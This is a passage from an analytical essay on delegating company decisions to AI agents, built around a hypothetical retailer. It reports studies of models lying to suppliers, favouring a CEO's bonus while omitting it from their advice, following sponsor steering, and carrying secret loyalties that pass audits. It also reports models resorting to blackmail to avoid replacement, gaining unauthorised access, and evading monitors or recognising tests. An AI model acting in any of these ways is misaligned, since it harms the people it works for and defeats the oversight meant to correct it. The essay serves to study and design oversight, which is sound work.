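Delegating to machines can also make people more cooperative. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) found this in a game where everyone risks losing money unless the group contributes enough. The results probably differ because contributing in this game protects a player's own money as well as everyone else's, whereas the die and tax experiments reward cheating. The same paper describes an older experiment in which people chose human agents who would give away the least, so people were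 already using others to act selfishly before AI.

### What a company can add to the instructions

The simplest remedy is an explicit limit, and Köbis and colleagues tested several. They gave the models a general reminder about fairness, a reminder that misreporting the die was dishonest, or a flat ban on misreporting it. They put each message either in the model's standing instructions or at the end of the principal's request. The flat ban at the end of the request worked best but usually did not eliminate cheating. GPT-4, the oldest of the four models, was the easiest to restrain.

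The most effective limits were the most specific ones, which is a problem for strategic decisions because a board entering a new country does not know exactly what it will need to forbid. It can still forbid the obvious things. TechRepublic suggests banning false claims to suppliers, price coordination with competitors and refusal of valid refunds, and putting these bans in the agent's own instructions rather than in a policy document it never reads. It also cites the Manager Coercion Benchmark, in which a clear instruction not to coerce anyone reduced the worst behaviour in every model tested.

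A company should repeat its tests whenever it changes models. Deceptive bargaining had largely disappeared in Claude Opus 4.8, but Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that it returned in Fable 5, which told a supplier about a cheaper distributor that did not exist. Of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol, only Sol lied.

Adding more measures helps with harms that the company can foresee but cannot easily ban. The retailer could tell its agent to earn at least £80,000 and, among the plans that do, choose the one likely to cause the fewest supplier complaints. The agent would then pick the harmless plan. But Holmström and Milgrom's problem remains for anything the company still doesn't measure, and an agent told to keep complaints low could do so by making them harder to submit.

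Legal duties cover more conduct in fewer words. British law requires company directors to consider relationships with suppliers and customers and the company's reputation for high standards, and the retailer could copy those duties into the agent's mandate. This would use the outside structure that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield described. But much harmful conduct is legal, and the approach also fails when the agent doesn't know a rule, as in Project Vend, where the agent nearly agreed to an onion contract that American law prohibits. It can fail even when the agent knows the rule, as Opus 5 did with price-fixing.

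The agent can ask the directors about situations that nobody foresaw. Suppose it prefers the £100,000 plan but sees a 10% chance that the plan does the £40,000 of harm, and the directors would know whether it does. If the harm is real, switching to the other plan gains the retailer £20,000, so asking is worth £2,000 on average. If the directors' time costs £1,000, the agent should ask whenever the chance of harm is above 5%.

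Telling an agent to ask when it is unsure helps only if someone answers and the agent notices that it is unsure. In the competitive version of the vending simulation, agents could email management, but every message got the same automatic reply, that the report "may or may not be acted upon". Opus 5 had no doubt about refunds, so a rule to ask when unsure would probably not have helped its customers, but a rule to pay valid refunds might have.

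## Whose interests the agent serves

A company's instructions to an AI agent come from particular people, whose interests differ from those of the company's owners and the model's provider. At the retailer, the head of international expansion writes the instructions, and she will have a bigger job if the company opens abroad. The owners want a good return on their money. The provider, which trained the model before the retailer used it, has its own commercial interests. Even an agent that follows its instructions perfectly will serve some of these interests better than others.

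### Five parties to one decision

The provider shapes how the model weighs safety, honesty and profit, and may earn more from some recommendations than from others. The retailer, as the deploying organisation, uses the agent for its own decisions and sets its mandate. The head of expansion writes the question and is the first to read the answer. The owners bear the losses. Staff, landlords and rival shopkeepers in the new country are affected by the result but do not instruct the agent.

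Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, use the term "shadow principals" for providers, advertisers and others who influence an agent without its user knowing. They call an agent a "double agent" if it quietly puts these parties' interests ahead of its user's.

When several principals share one agent, economists call the problem common agency. Suppose the directors want to invest £50 million, the head of expansion wants £70 million, and the agent averages the two requests and invests £60 million. If the head of expansion expects the agent to average, she asks for £90 million and gets the £70 million she wanted. The directors then ask for £30 million, which brings the investment back to £60 million. Both sides are now misstating what they want, so the agent knows less about their preferences than it did before.

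Sharing an agent also weakens monitoring. If a thorough check of the agent costs £30,000 and saves each of the five parties £20,000, it is worth £100,000 in total, but no single party gains enough to pay for it. The retailer may also assume that the provider has tested the model for bias, while the provider assumes that customers will test it for their own use.

### The manager and the owners

In *Loyalty Capture*, So and Imas (2026) tested whether an AI system favours the manager it reports to. They asked eight models from eight companies for investment advice at a fictional firm, and used two sentences to tell the model whether it reported to the chief executive, the board or an external auditor. The papers given to the model also showed that the chief executive would get a $250,000 bonus if operating income reached $9.8 million. In half the trials, forecast income was $30,000 short of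 this target, and in most of those the firm could close the gap by cutting a research programme or a marketing campaign. Every model was instructed to be objective and to consider long-term value, and none was asked to help with the bonus.

When the bonus was at risk, models reporting to the chief executive recommended cutting 8.1 percentage points more of the budget than when it was safe. The shift was 3.5 points for models reporting to the board and 4.3 for those reporting to the auditor. Some response to a profit shortfall may be sensible, so only the extra 4 points or so under the chief executive are evidence of loyalty to the boss. The effect is modest, and the gap between chief executive and auditor falls just short of statistical significance. A follow-up is more convincing. Its four models all reported to the chief executive, and the shift was 12.2 points when the bonus was the chief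 executive's and 4.2 when it was a colleague's.

Three of the eight models showed no clear effect, and newer models have replaced most of the eight. But the bias can be hard to see in a model that has it. In one trial, the model's reasoning included a calculation that the cut would secure the bonus and a remark that the bonus should not drive the decision. Its recommendation to the chief executive proposed the cut, citing a chemist's departure and pressure on margins, and did not mention the bonus. A director who read only the recommendation would have had no reason to suspect bias, though So and Imas do not treat the omission as proof of deliberate concealment.

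Telling models to consider all stakeholders barely helped. Telling them that the bonus was a conflict of interest and must not influence the advice reduced the shift from 9.7 points to 1.9. At the retailer, the board should write this instruction, because the head of expansion is unlikely to write it about herself.

### Limits that the provider sets

The provider influences every recommendation through training, even if it has never heard of the retailer. Park calls the range of recommendations that a trained model can realistically produce its "behavioural feasible set". The retailer's instructions can change what the model recommends within that range, but only the provider can change the range itself. If an employee had different priorities, the retailer could argue with them, change their job or rewrite their contract.

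Park's model shows why strong defaults are hard to shift. Suppose a model picks the cautious option with probability *p* when the question is neutral, where *p* is above one half. To make it pick the other option at least half the time, the company's instructions must move its behaviour by at least

−½ ln(4*p*(1 − *p*)),

on a standard measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities. This comes to 0.51 when *p* is 90%, 1.61 when it is 99% and 2.76 when it is 99.9%. If the provider's training permits a movement of only 1, the company can reverse the 90% default but not the other two.

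To test this, Park wrote 20 business dilemmas, each with a cautious option and a more profitable one. In one, contamination at a food factory is within the legal limit but rising, and the company can keep producing or stop to find the source. Each model answered 50 times with neutral wording and 50 times under each of three pressures: duty to shareholders, looming bankruptcy and competition. Park counted a reversal when a model favoured the cautious option under neutral wording but the profitable one under pressure.

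| Model | Dilemmas where it first favoured caution | Reversals under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before value training | 10 of 20 | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after value training | 19 of 20 | 8.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 25% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 1.7% |

The two Llama rows are the best evidence because they compare the same model before and after training, although that training also taught it to follow instructions. GPT and Claude never reversed on safety or honesty. On harm to third parties, GPT reversed 78% of the time and Claude 11%, so a company's choice of provider partly determines the advice it can get.

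Park also had both versions of Llama rank five groups by priority in eight business decisions. Before training, the model ranked shareholders first 69% of the time and customers first 8% of the time. After training, it ranked shareholders first 28% of the time and customers first 42%. The rankings were almost as lopsided as before, so the training had mostly replaced one set of priorities with another. A retailer that switched models could change the priority its agent gives to shareholders without knowing it.

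Park concludes that better prompting cannot solve the problem, but the experiment does not fully support this. The pressures were short and generic, whereas a company with a good reason for choosing the profitable option would give that reason. For example, evidence that a faulty sensor had caused the high contamination readings might well have changed a model's answer. All four models are also small, and a company that runs an open model on its own computers can retrain it.

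A more basic objection is that many of these limits are worth having. Park drew the dilemmas partly from real cases in which people died, including Boeing's 737 MAX and Takata's airbags. A model that resisted commercial pressure might have protected those companies as well as the public. An agent that refuses to help with fraud also protects owners from their own managers. The retailer's owners would want the agent, like their finance director, to refuse to inflate a sales forecast for the head of expansion.

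This defence is weaker when the company has a legitimate reason to depart from the provider's values. Park gives the example of an organisation that must by law ration medical resources on clinical grounds, but whose model classifies this as discrimination. The organisation would have to accept the limit, change provider or decide without AI. Park also suggests that managers may delegate their most contested decisions because the model rules some options out, which replaces a political argument with a technical answer. At the retailer, the model's answer could settle a dispute over closing a loss-making shop without any director having to defend the choice.

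### Commercial steering

A provider or platform could also steer advice for money. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 models recommend flights, with instructions that encouraged but did not require them to favour sponsoring airlines. Eighteen models recommended a sponsored flight more than half the time, even though it cost almost twice as much as the alternative. Grok 4.1 Fast did so 83% of the time and Claude 4.5 Opus 28%. GPT-5.1 usually did not disclose the sponsorship when it recommended a sponsored flight.

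These results show that many models will go along with steering, but they don't show that providers are doing it. Users can also resist steering. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that one short user instruction removed the sponsorship effect in all twelve models tested, except when the sponsored product was harmful.

So far, providers have mostly kept advertising apart from advice. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) found no publicly documented system that auctions places inside an answer. OpenAI selects advertisements outside the system that generates ChatGPT's replies, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). But OpenAI's advertising business was worth $1 billion a year by August 2026, which gives the company an incentive to let advertising influence ChatGPT's advice.

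More direct evidence shows that models favour their own makers. Dubash and Friedler (2026), in *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations*, found that models ranked their own company's products 0.2 positions higher than test results justified. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) found a similar bias in computer code, and a stronger one when models worked as agents. The providers may not have intended this bias. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), models told they were a fictional system called Kingo strongly preferred the fictional company that had supposedly made it. The retailer should therefore be wary when an agent recommends AI or cloud services, but the provider probably has no stake in which country the retailer enters.

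An agent could also steer the directors through the questions it asks. It could ask how much they value busy streets, a criterion that favors one country, and never ask about rents. The directors would answer honestly and still get the wrong country. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) examined this method in a simulated shopping test, so it does not show that any real platform uses it.

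### Secret loyalties

A model has a secret loyalty if someone has deliberately made it advance a particular party's interests without telling its users. For example, a model might be trained to favour one bidder whenever a company is for sale.

The post *a research agenda for secret loyalties* describes work by Lamerton and Roger, who built simple secretly loyal models by training Qwen 2.5 models to favour a chosen party under specific conditions. Auditors who could test the models only from outside could not tell them from ordinary ones. Questioning the models directly never revealed the loyalty, even when the auditors knew roughly what sort to look for.

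The closest case to a secret loyalty in a public product is ambiguous. In July 2025, users found that Grok 4, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, consulted Musk's stated views before answering some political questions. xAI said this was unintended and came from the model's knowledge of who had made it. A deliberate secret loyalty in a commercial model therefore remains only a possibility. *AI Integrity* (2026) judged that the models of June 2026 were not capable of a more sophisticated kind, in which a model looks for its own opportunities to help an attacker, but expected that this might soon change.

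Someone who plants a secret loyalty in an AI agent is unlikely to target a clothing retailer, and more likely to target a sovereign wealth fund or an arms manufacturer. Such an organization could give the agent the same acquisition case twice, with the companies' names swapped, and check whether its advice favors the same name both times. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* similarly argues that a loyalty to a specific party gives defenders something definite to look for. But swapping names would miss a loyalty that appears only after a rare trigger, such as a particular phrase in a document.

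### Aims nobody intended

Training can also produce behaviour that nobody wanted. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, cite Anthropic's experiments in simulated workplaces. In at least some cases, models from every developer tested resorted to acts such as blackmail or leaking secrets to competitors when that was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals.

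Rauba and colleagues interpret this and similar evidence as showing that models acquire goals of their own, such as self-preservation. Another possible explanation is that the scenario resembles stories in the model's training data. The experiments also gave the models no harmless option, so they are weak evidence of how often this would happen in an ordinary company. The retailer can still avoid one obvious conflict by not asking an agent whether a competitor's product should replace it.

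Making agents more capable will not necessarily make them more loyal. *Loyal Agents* (2026) reports that training for capability alone did not teach agents to protect the interests of the people they represented, because it never exposed them to situations where interests conflict.

### When agents delegate to other agents

An agent given a large task may divide it among other agents. Suppose the retailer's board instructs the head of expansion, who instructs a lead agent. The lead agent asks a property agent to find sites, the property agent asks a document agent to read the leases, and the document agent asks a translation agent to put them into English. The board's intention passes through five handoffs and could be lost at any of them.

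In Rauba and colleagues' account, the principal at each link lacks information both before and after it delegates. Beforehand, the property agent does not know how good the document agent is at foreign leases, which is hidden information about the agent itself. Afterwards, it receives a one-page summary of 300 pages. It cannot tell whether the document agent read all of them (hidden action) or whether it noticed a break clause and left it out (hidden information again). The lead agent then receives a summary of that summary. Passing everything up the chain would not solve this, because the lead agent can take in only so much text and would end up doing all the work itself.

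Information can be lost in this way even if every agent is honest. If each of the five links passes on the intention faithfully 98% of the time and errors are independent, the intention arrives intact about 90% of the time (0.98⁵). With ten links, the figure is 82%. A check that caught and corrected half of the errors at each of the five links would raise the 90% to 95%.

If all the agents run on the same model, their errors may not be independent. If the five links always failed together, the intention would get through intact 98% of the time, more often than if they failed independently. But such agents would be poor at catching one another's mistakes, and one misunderstanding could affect every lease at once.

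Small biases also add up. *Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) shows that the gap between the last agent's aims and the original principal's welfare is the sum of the gaps added at each link. If each of the five links adds a £4 million bias towards spending, the last agent will be biased towards spending £20 million too much. This is the same bias as in the standard delegation example, but checking any single link would reveal at most a fifth of it. Biases in opposite directions would cancel out, but copies of one model are probably biased in the same direction.

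### Compared with human managers

Human managers also serve themselves, often more deliberately. An AI agent has no career to protect, but it can still act to protect its boss's career. In So and Imas's experiment, the chief executive had $250,000 at stake, and a human analyst hoping for promotion might have tried even harder to please the executive. So and Imas did not test people, so nobody knows whether the models did better or worse than human analysts would have.

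The usual remedies for self-serving managers do not transfer well to AI agents. Rauba and colleagues describe a mine owner who cannot see how hard a worker digs. Promising the worker a $100 bonus for a large find raises the owner's expected profit from $1,000 to about $1,433. A bonus like this doesn't motivate an AI agent. The retailer could pay the provider by results instead, but the provider has thousands of other customers and little reason to retrain a model for one of them.

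A manager also has a reputation to protect, because one known for lying to her board will struggle to find another job. An agent has no future job to lose. Its provider does have a reputation, and the same fault would affect many customers at once, so the provider has good reason to fix faults that become public but less reason to look for ones nobody has noticed.

The retailer can switch an agent off, but the threat of replacement improves the agent's behaviour only if it acts to avoid being replaced. In Anthropic's experiments, that threat was one of the things that led agents to use blackmail. The retailer also can't recover its losses from the agent, which has no money, so a person or a company has to bear any liability.

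AI agents allow some checks that would be impossible with people. So and Imas suggest repeating the same task, varying only whether the boss gains from the answer, and seeing whether the advice changes. The retailer could run its market-entry case 400 times with a bonus for the head of expansion and 400 times without one. The margin of error on the difference in how often the agent recommends entry would be about 7 percentage points, so the test would clearly detect a 12-point shift but might miss a 4-point one. A human manager asked the same question 800 times would soon realise it was a test. An agent might also recognise the test and behave better than usual.

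If a decision turns out badly, the retailer can replay it from the saved documents with one thing changed, such as whom the agent reports to. If the model has seen only the original documents, its second answer, unlike a manager's, will not be influenced by knowing how the decision turned out. The retailer can also inspect the agent's written reasoning, which in So and Imas's example contained the bonus calculation that the final recommendation left out. Such reasoning is often incomplete, and a company that rents a model cannot inspect its internal workings. The company may also be unable to replay last year's decision if the provider has withdrawn that version of the model, so it should settle access to old versions in the contract before it delegates anything important.

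## What human oversight can and cannot catch

A company that doubts an agent's judgement or loyalty can have people check the agent's work. Checking works well for frequent, reversible decisions whose mistakes are easy to recognise. The retailer's directors can review every strategic decision because there are few of them, but they may not be able to tell good ones from bad.

### Five ways to oversee an agent

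Human oversight can require a person to approve the agent's actions in advance or check a sample of them afterwards. A spending limit caps what the agent can commit. Staged authority starts the agent with a small mandate and widens it as good results come in. A person can also have the power to stop the agent at any time.

The retailer could use all five on one agent by approving every lease, checking a sample of stock orders each Friday, capping each order at £20,000, letting the agent work in one city before adding others, and giving two managers the means to switch it off.

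A spending limit works even if nobody can judge the agent's decisions, because it restricts only their size. But it has to cover totals as well as single orders, since an agent that places 400 orders a day under a cap of £20,000 per order could still spend £8 million a day.

*Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, divides AI oversight by timing into audits before deployment, monitoring during operation and investigation after incidents. Timing matters because a late check may find a mistake after the company can no longer reverse some of the damage.

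### When a review pays for itself

A review is worth doing when the loss it prevents, on average, exceeds its cost:

chance of error × loss from an error × chance that the reviewer catches it > cost of review.

Suppose the retailer's agent is about to place an order with an American supplier. The order has a 2% chance of being a mistake, a mistake would cost $500,000, and a reviewer would catch it 70% of the time. The review prevents an average loss of 0.02 × $500,000 × 0.7 = $7,000, so the retailer should do it if it costs $500. At that price, the review would only break even if a mistake cost about $35,700, or if the chance of a mistake were about 0.14%.

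Reviewers also block good decisions. If this reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of sound orders, each worth $20,000 to the retailer, those rejections cost another $980 on average and reduce the review's net gain from $6,500 to $5,520.

Whether to review a decision before or after the agent acts depends on how much of the loss can be recovered afterwards. If the retailer can recover 80% by cancelling the order the next day, a next-day review saves $5,600 of the $7,000. Making the agent wait for approval is then worthwhile only if the delay costs less than the remaining $1,400. If the retailer can recover only 10%, the later review saves $700, and waiting for approval is worthwhile if the delay costs less than $6,300.

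For a decision as large as entering a country, the rule almost always justifies a review, even a poor one. Suppose the agent has a 30% chance of being wrong, a mistake would cost £40 million, and the directors would notice it only 5% of the time. Their review is worth £600,000, far more than a week of their time costs. But it removes only that amount from an expected loss of £12 million, so a decision can pass the rule and still be unsafe to delegate.

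### More decisions than anyone can read

The rule also assumes a reviewer is available. Suppose an agent makes 400 decisions a day, 1% of them bad, and its reviewer has time to read 80. She still catches 70% of the bad decisions she sees. The number of bad decisions she stops depends on which 80 she reads.

| How she chooses what to read | Bad decisions she sees, of 4 a day | Bad decisions she stops |
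|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.8 | 0.56 |
| The 80 largest, if all the bad ones are among them | 4 | 2.8 |
| The 80 largest, if errors have nothing to do with size | 0.8 | 0.56 |
| Those that an automated monitor flags | 3.6 | 2.52 |

The last row is for a hypothetical monitor that flags 90% of bad decisions and 5% of good ones. It would send the reviewer about 23 decisions a day, well within her capacity. If it flagged 20% of the good ones, she would have about 83 a day to read and could not keep up.

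Reading faster may not help. Skimming all 400 would give her a fifth of the time for each, and it would work better than a random sample only if she still caught more than 14% of the errors.

Random sampling stops few errors, but it is a good way to discover a problem. Over five days, the reviewer has about a 95% chance of catching at least one bad decision, which may be a small one that nobody thought to look for. The retailer could therefore have her read the flagged decisions first and spend the rest of the day on a random sample.

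The monitor is typically another advanced AI agent, which reviews the first agent's actions and the reasoning text it writes while planning them, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a report from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). If the monitor finds something worrying, it can trigger an automatic safeguard or call in a person (AISI, *Technical primer*, 2026).

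Searching old records has the same capacity problem on a larger scale. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. It later discovered that the scan had missed a set of transcripts, which included the fourth case. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. The first stage flagged 9.2 million, which would take one person more than 300 years to read at 80 a day. Anthropic had Claude review them and found nothing else as serious.

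### How approval becomes a formality

If 1% of an agent's decisions are bad, a reviewer who approves everything is right 99% of the time. If the agent improves and only 0.1% are bad, a reviewer who checks a random sample of 80 a day will get a bad one about once every 12 days. She then has little reason to expect a mistake in the next file, and her record looks much the same whether she reads it or not. The agent effectively makes the decisions, although she keeps the formal authority to refuse them.

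Experiments show that people can trust automated advice too much or too little. Jennifer Logg and colleagues found in 2019 that people often gave more weight to the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found in 2015 that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes often avoided it, even when it was more accurate than the human alternative. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, adds that reliance depends on how the recommendation is presented. These experiments used much simpler systems than today's agents, which can also write a persuasive case for each proposal, probably making it easier for people to agree.

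Deferring to an AI model is sometimes right. In the Kickstarter tournament, combining the best investor's ranking with the best model's made the forecast worse. But a reviewer who defers on every decision adds nothing, so the company should not count her as a safeguard.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* describes how people in long chains of agents develop a "zone of indifference", a range of decisions they accept without scrutiny. Frequent requests for approval make this worse, because people who get too many start to approve them by habit. They may end up in a "moral crumple zone", where they are blamed for results they had no meaningful control over.

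The paper proposes making approval harder only when the stakes or the uncertainty are high. A routine coat order would go straight through, while an unusual lease would need a written justification from the person approving it. The paper also suggests giving people some work that an agent could have done, so that they can still judge the agent's work. Both measures take reviewers' time, so they suit a company that sends its reviewers 23 decisions a day better than one that sends them 400.

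A company can test whether its reviewers are paying attention by planting mistakes. If the retailer slipped two faulty orders a day into the reviewer's pile, it would have 100 test cases after ten working weeks and could estimate her catch rate to within about 9 percentage points. It could not test its directors this way on decisions about foreign markets, because they see too few cases and nobody knows the right answers.

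### Matching oversight to the task

*Intelligent AI Delegation*, which three Google DeepMind researchers published in February 2026, sets out a system for deciding how closely to watch an agent. A company using it first rates each task on features such as how serious a failure would be, how hard the result is to check and whether anyone could undo it. The company delegates work only if it can verify the result, and otherwise divides the work into smaller pieces until it can check each one.

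Suppose the retailer wants an agent to find premises in a foreign city. The task "find good sites" is hard to verify, so the retailer splits it into four tasks that a local surveyor could check: listing vacant shops, counting passers-by, summarising leases and negotiating rents.

An agent's permissions depend on the stakes. It has standing permission for routine, reversible work. For high-stakes work, it gets access only while the task lasts and, where appropriate, only after a person approves. Agents without a good record face spending caps and compulsory oversight, which the company relaxes as they earn trust. An agent that hands part of a job to another agent can pass on only the permissions that part needs, so a translation agent could read a lease but not sign it.

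Monitoring continues while the agent works. The company might check only the result of a short, unimportant task, but it would also follow the intermediate steps of a long or critical one. If a reversible task fails, the system can automatically give it to another agent, but if the task is irreversible and critical, the system must stop or call a person. If an agent behaves suspiciously or its reputation drops suddenly, a circuit breaker immediately cancels the agent's permissions all along the chain of agents.

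The framework is an untested proposal, so it gives no figures for how many errors the review rule would catch or what the rule would cost. It fits the retailer's property search better than its strategy, because every lease summary could be accurate and every rent fair, and entering the country could still be a mistake. Reputation has a similar weakness, since an agent can build a good record by accepting only easy tasks, as noted in the paper. Ten thousand successful coat deliveries would be little evidence that the agent should be trusted to buy a competitor.

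### Adjusting authority as evidence accumulates

Dixon's policy, published in June 2026, calculates how much authority an AI system should have and revises the figure as evidence arrives. It needs two recommendations for each decision, one from the AI system and one from a reference process that the organisation has checked independently. The organisation then acts on a weighted average of the two:

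action = α × AI recommendation + (1 − α) × reference recommendation.

If the AI system recommends investing £70 million and the retailer's planning department recommends £40 million, an α of 0.25 gives an investment of £47.5 million. The retailer ignores the AI system when α is 0 and follows its recommendation completely when α is 1.

To choose α, the organisation first updates its beliefs about the world. Suppose the retailer thinks there is a 60% chance that the foreign market is strong, and the AI system's evidence favours a strong market by 80 to 20. This gives 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 for a strong market and 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 for a weak one. The retailer's new belief in a strong market is 0.48 / (0.48 + 0.08), or about 86%.

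The organisation then calculates a warning measure that Dixon calls Belief-at-Risk:

Belief-at-Risk = *H* × (1 + *D*) × *C*,

where *H* is how uncertain the organisation is, on a scale from 0 to 1, *D* is how far its beliefs have just moved and *C* is the loss it expects. Finally, it picks the α that gives the best expected return after several penalties. These cover operational risk, Belief-at-Risk in proportion to α, departures from the reference recommendation and the cost of intervening. The calculation includes effects on later decisions, and a cautious board can raise the penalty on Belief-at-Risk to give the AI system less authority.

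Belief-at-Risk can fall while the expected loss rises. Suppose a weak market would cost the retailer £10 million and its beliefs are steady. If it thinks a weak market is 50% likely, Belief-at-Risk is 1 × 1 × 5 = 5. If it becomes 99% sure that the market is weak, *H* falls to 0.08 and Belief-at-Risk falls to 0.8, although the expected loss has almost doubled. The separate penalty for operational risk may correct for this, but a board that watched only Belief-at-Risk would become less concerned as the expected loss grew.

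More usefully, an AI system gets no extra authority for sounding confident. Dixon proves that α stays the same if only the system's stated confidence changes, because stated confidence does not enter the calculation directly.

Dixon tested the policy in simulated financial markets with AI systems of varying quality, running each scenario 500 times. The table gives average annual growth.

| Simulated AI system | Reference process alone | AI alone | Dixon's policy |
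|---|---|---|---|
| Consistently bad | 2.0% | −0.4% | 1.3% |
| Fragile | 5.3% | −2.5% | 5.6% |
| Improving | 4.1% | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| Perfect | 4.7% | 8.9% | 6.1% |

With the fragile system, the policy limited the worst fall in value to 12.5%, compared with 34.8% when the AI acted alone. But with the perfect system, it captured only a third of the available gain.

In a comparison with five simpler rules, the policy scored highest in three of four scenarios. In the fourth, where the AI was persistently poor, a rule that pulled decisions back towards the reference process did slightly better. But the scores were based on the kind of objective the policy is designed to maximise. On risk-adjusted investment returns, the policy only tied in average rank with a rule based on the AI's stated confidence. Dixon also replayed historical market data with stored AI outputs and reports consistent behaviour,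 but has not tested the policy on an AI system in live use.

Financial markets suit this method because results arrive constantly and an investor can easily hold a mixture of two portfolios. The retailer could invest a compromise amount, but it cannot partly sign a lease. It would also learn very slowly because it rarely enters new countries.

### What monitors can still see

Both designs depend on whether the organisation can see what an agent is doing, and this is getting harder. AISI's December 2026 report found that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In the technical paper behind the report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that some were weakening faster than they had anticipated.

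Models can now do harder tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves a monitor less to read. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on this change, adds that models sometimes behave differently when someone is monitoring them. In a simulated test where the monitor saw only actions, recent models went undetected more often than earlier ones. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) quotes OpenAI's description of "a substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning, and argues that developers should regularly publish figures on this.

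AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. In the earlier example, if the monitor flagged 50% of bad decisions instead of 90%, the reviewer would stop 1.4 a day instead of 2.52. The retailer can partly protect itself by using records the agent does not write. A bank statement shows what the agent paid, and a landlord's copy of the lease shows what it signed, even if people can read little of its reasoning.

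The retailer also relies on its provider's assurances, which are hard to check from outside. In August 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The evaluation group METR examined that rating in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the rating was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that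 Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Their review was fairly light. It drew only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto it, though it made no redactions. The risk of a catastrophe is also very different from the risk of signing a bad lease. But if a model is safe mainly because it is not yet capable enough to do serious harm, a company cannot assume that the next version will be safe too.

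### Why passing a test may prove little

Suppose the retailer thinks there is a 10% chance that an agent would invent supplier quotes when doing so was to its advantage. The retailer runs a test that catches such an agent 80% of the time and that an honest agent always passes. If the agent passes, the chance that it is dishonest falls to about 2% (0.02 / 0.92).

If a dishonest agent suspects a test 96% of the time and behaves well whenever it does, it will pass almost 97% of the time. A pass then lowers the retailer's estimate of the probability that the agent is dishonest only from 10% to 9.7%.

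The 96% figure comes from a real case, but the dishonesty is hypothetical. In 96% of runs in one AISI test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, 凤凰网科技 reports. A model can consider this possibility without believing it, and an honest model might do so too. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

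A model's suspicion that it is being tested would do less harm if the model were equally suspicious during real tasks, because it would then behave well in those too. Chen and colleagues' method of hiding whether a task is real relies on this. A model that can tell tests from real tasks is dangerous because it could behave well only in the tests.

Evidence from ordinary use helps because the model has less reason to think it is being tested. In METR's earlier *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), weeks of public use without a major incident added to the reviewers' confidence. That evidence covers only incidents that somebody noticed, so the retailer should actively look for problems, for example by phoning a few suppliers each month to ask what the agent has told them.

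### Stopping an agent in time

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued in October 2026 that companies should treat an advanced model like any powerful insider who might make mistakes or be compromised. He also argued that an authorised person should always be able to stop it mid-task. Companies already have controls for such insiders. For example, many do not let the same employee add a new supplier and approve payments to it. With this approach, the retailer does not have to settle whether its agent is loyal, because the same controls limit the damage from a mistake, a hidden bias or an outside attack.

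Human oversight can detect a problem quickly but take much longer to stop it. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) links to an OpenAI case in which the company's monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI ended the run two and a half hours after the review began. An agent that makes 400 decisions in an eight-hour day would make 125 in those two and a half hours.

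The retailer could instead have a serious flag pause the agent automatically and let a person decide whether to restart it. This would be disruptive if it happened 23 times a day, so for most flags the system should hold only the decision in question. Someone also has to do the agent's work while it is paused, since the shops still need coats. AISI could accept a long pause when agents in one of its security tests went beyond their task and took action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute suspended its highest-risk tests until it had added real-time monitoring and tighter limits on internet access.

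Switching off an agent does not cancel a lease it has signed. But a company can sometimes pay to make a decision easier to reverse. Suppose a retailer can lease a shop for ten years at £1 million a year, or at £1.1 million a year with a break clause that lets it leave after three years. If the shop has a 30% chance of failing by then, the expected cost is £8.7 million with the clause and £10 million without it. The directors could tell the agent to sign only leases with a break clause.

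## When many organisations use AI agents at once

A company can test its agent, limit what the agent can spend and monitor it, and still be worse off once other companies have agents too. Suppose the retailer would pay up to £1.1 million a year for a shop and the landlord would accept as little as £900,000, which leaves £200,000 to share. If the retailer tells its agent to refuse any deal that gives the retailer less than £120,000 of that, and the landlord's agent is flexible, the retailer does well. But if the landlord has given its agent the same order, no rent satisfies both and the shop stays empty.

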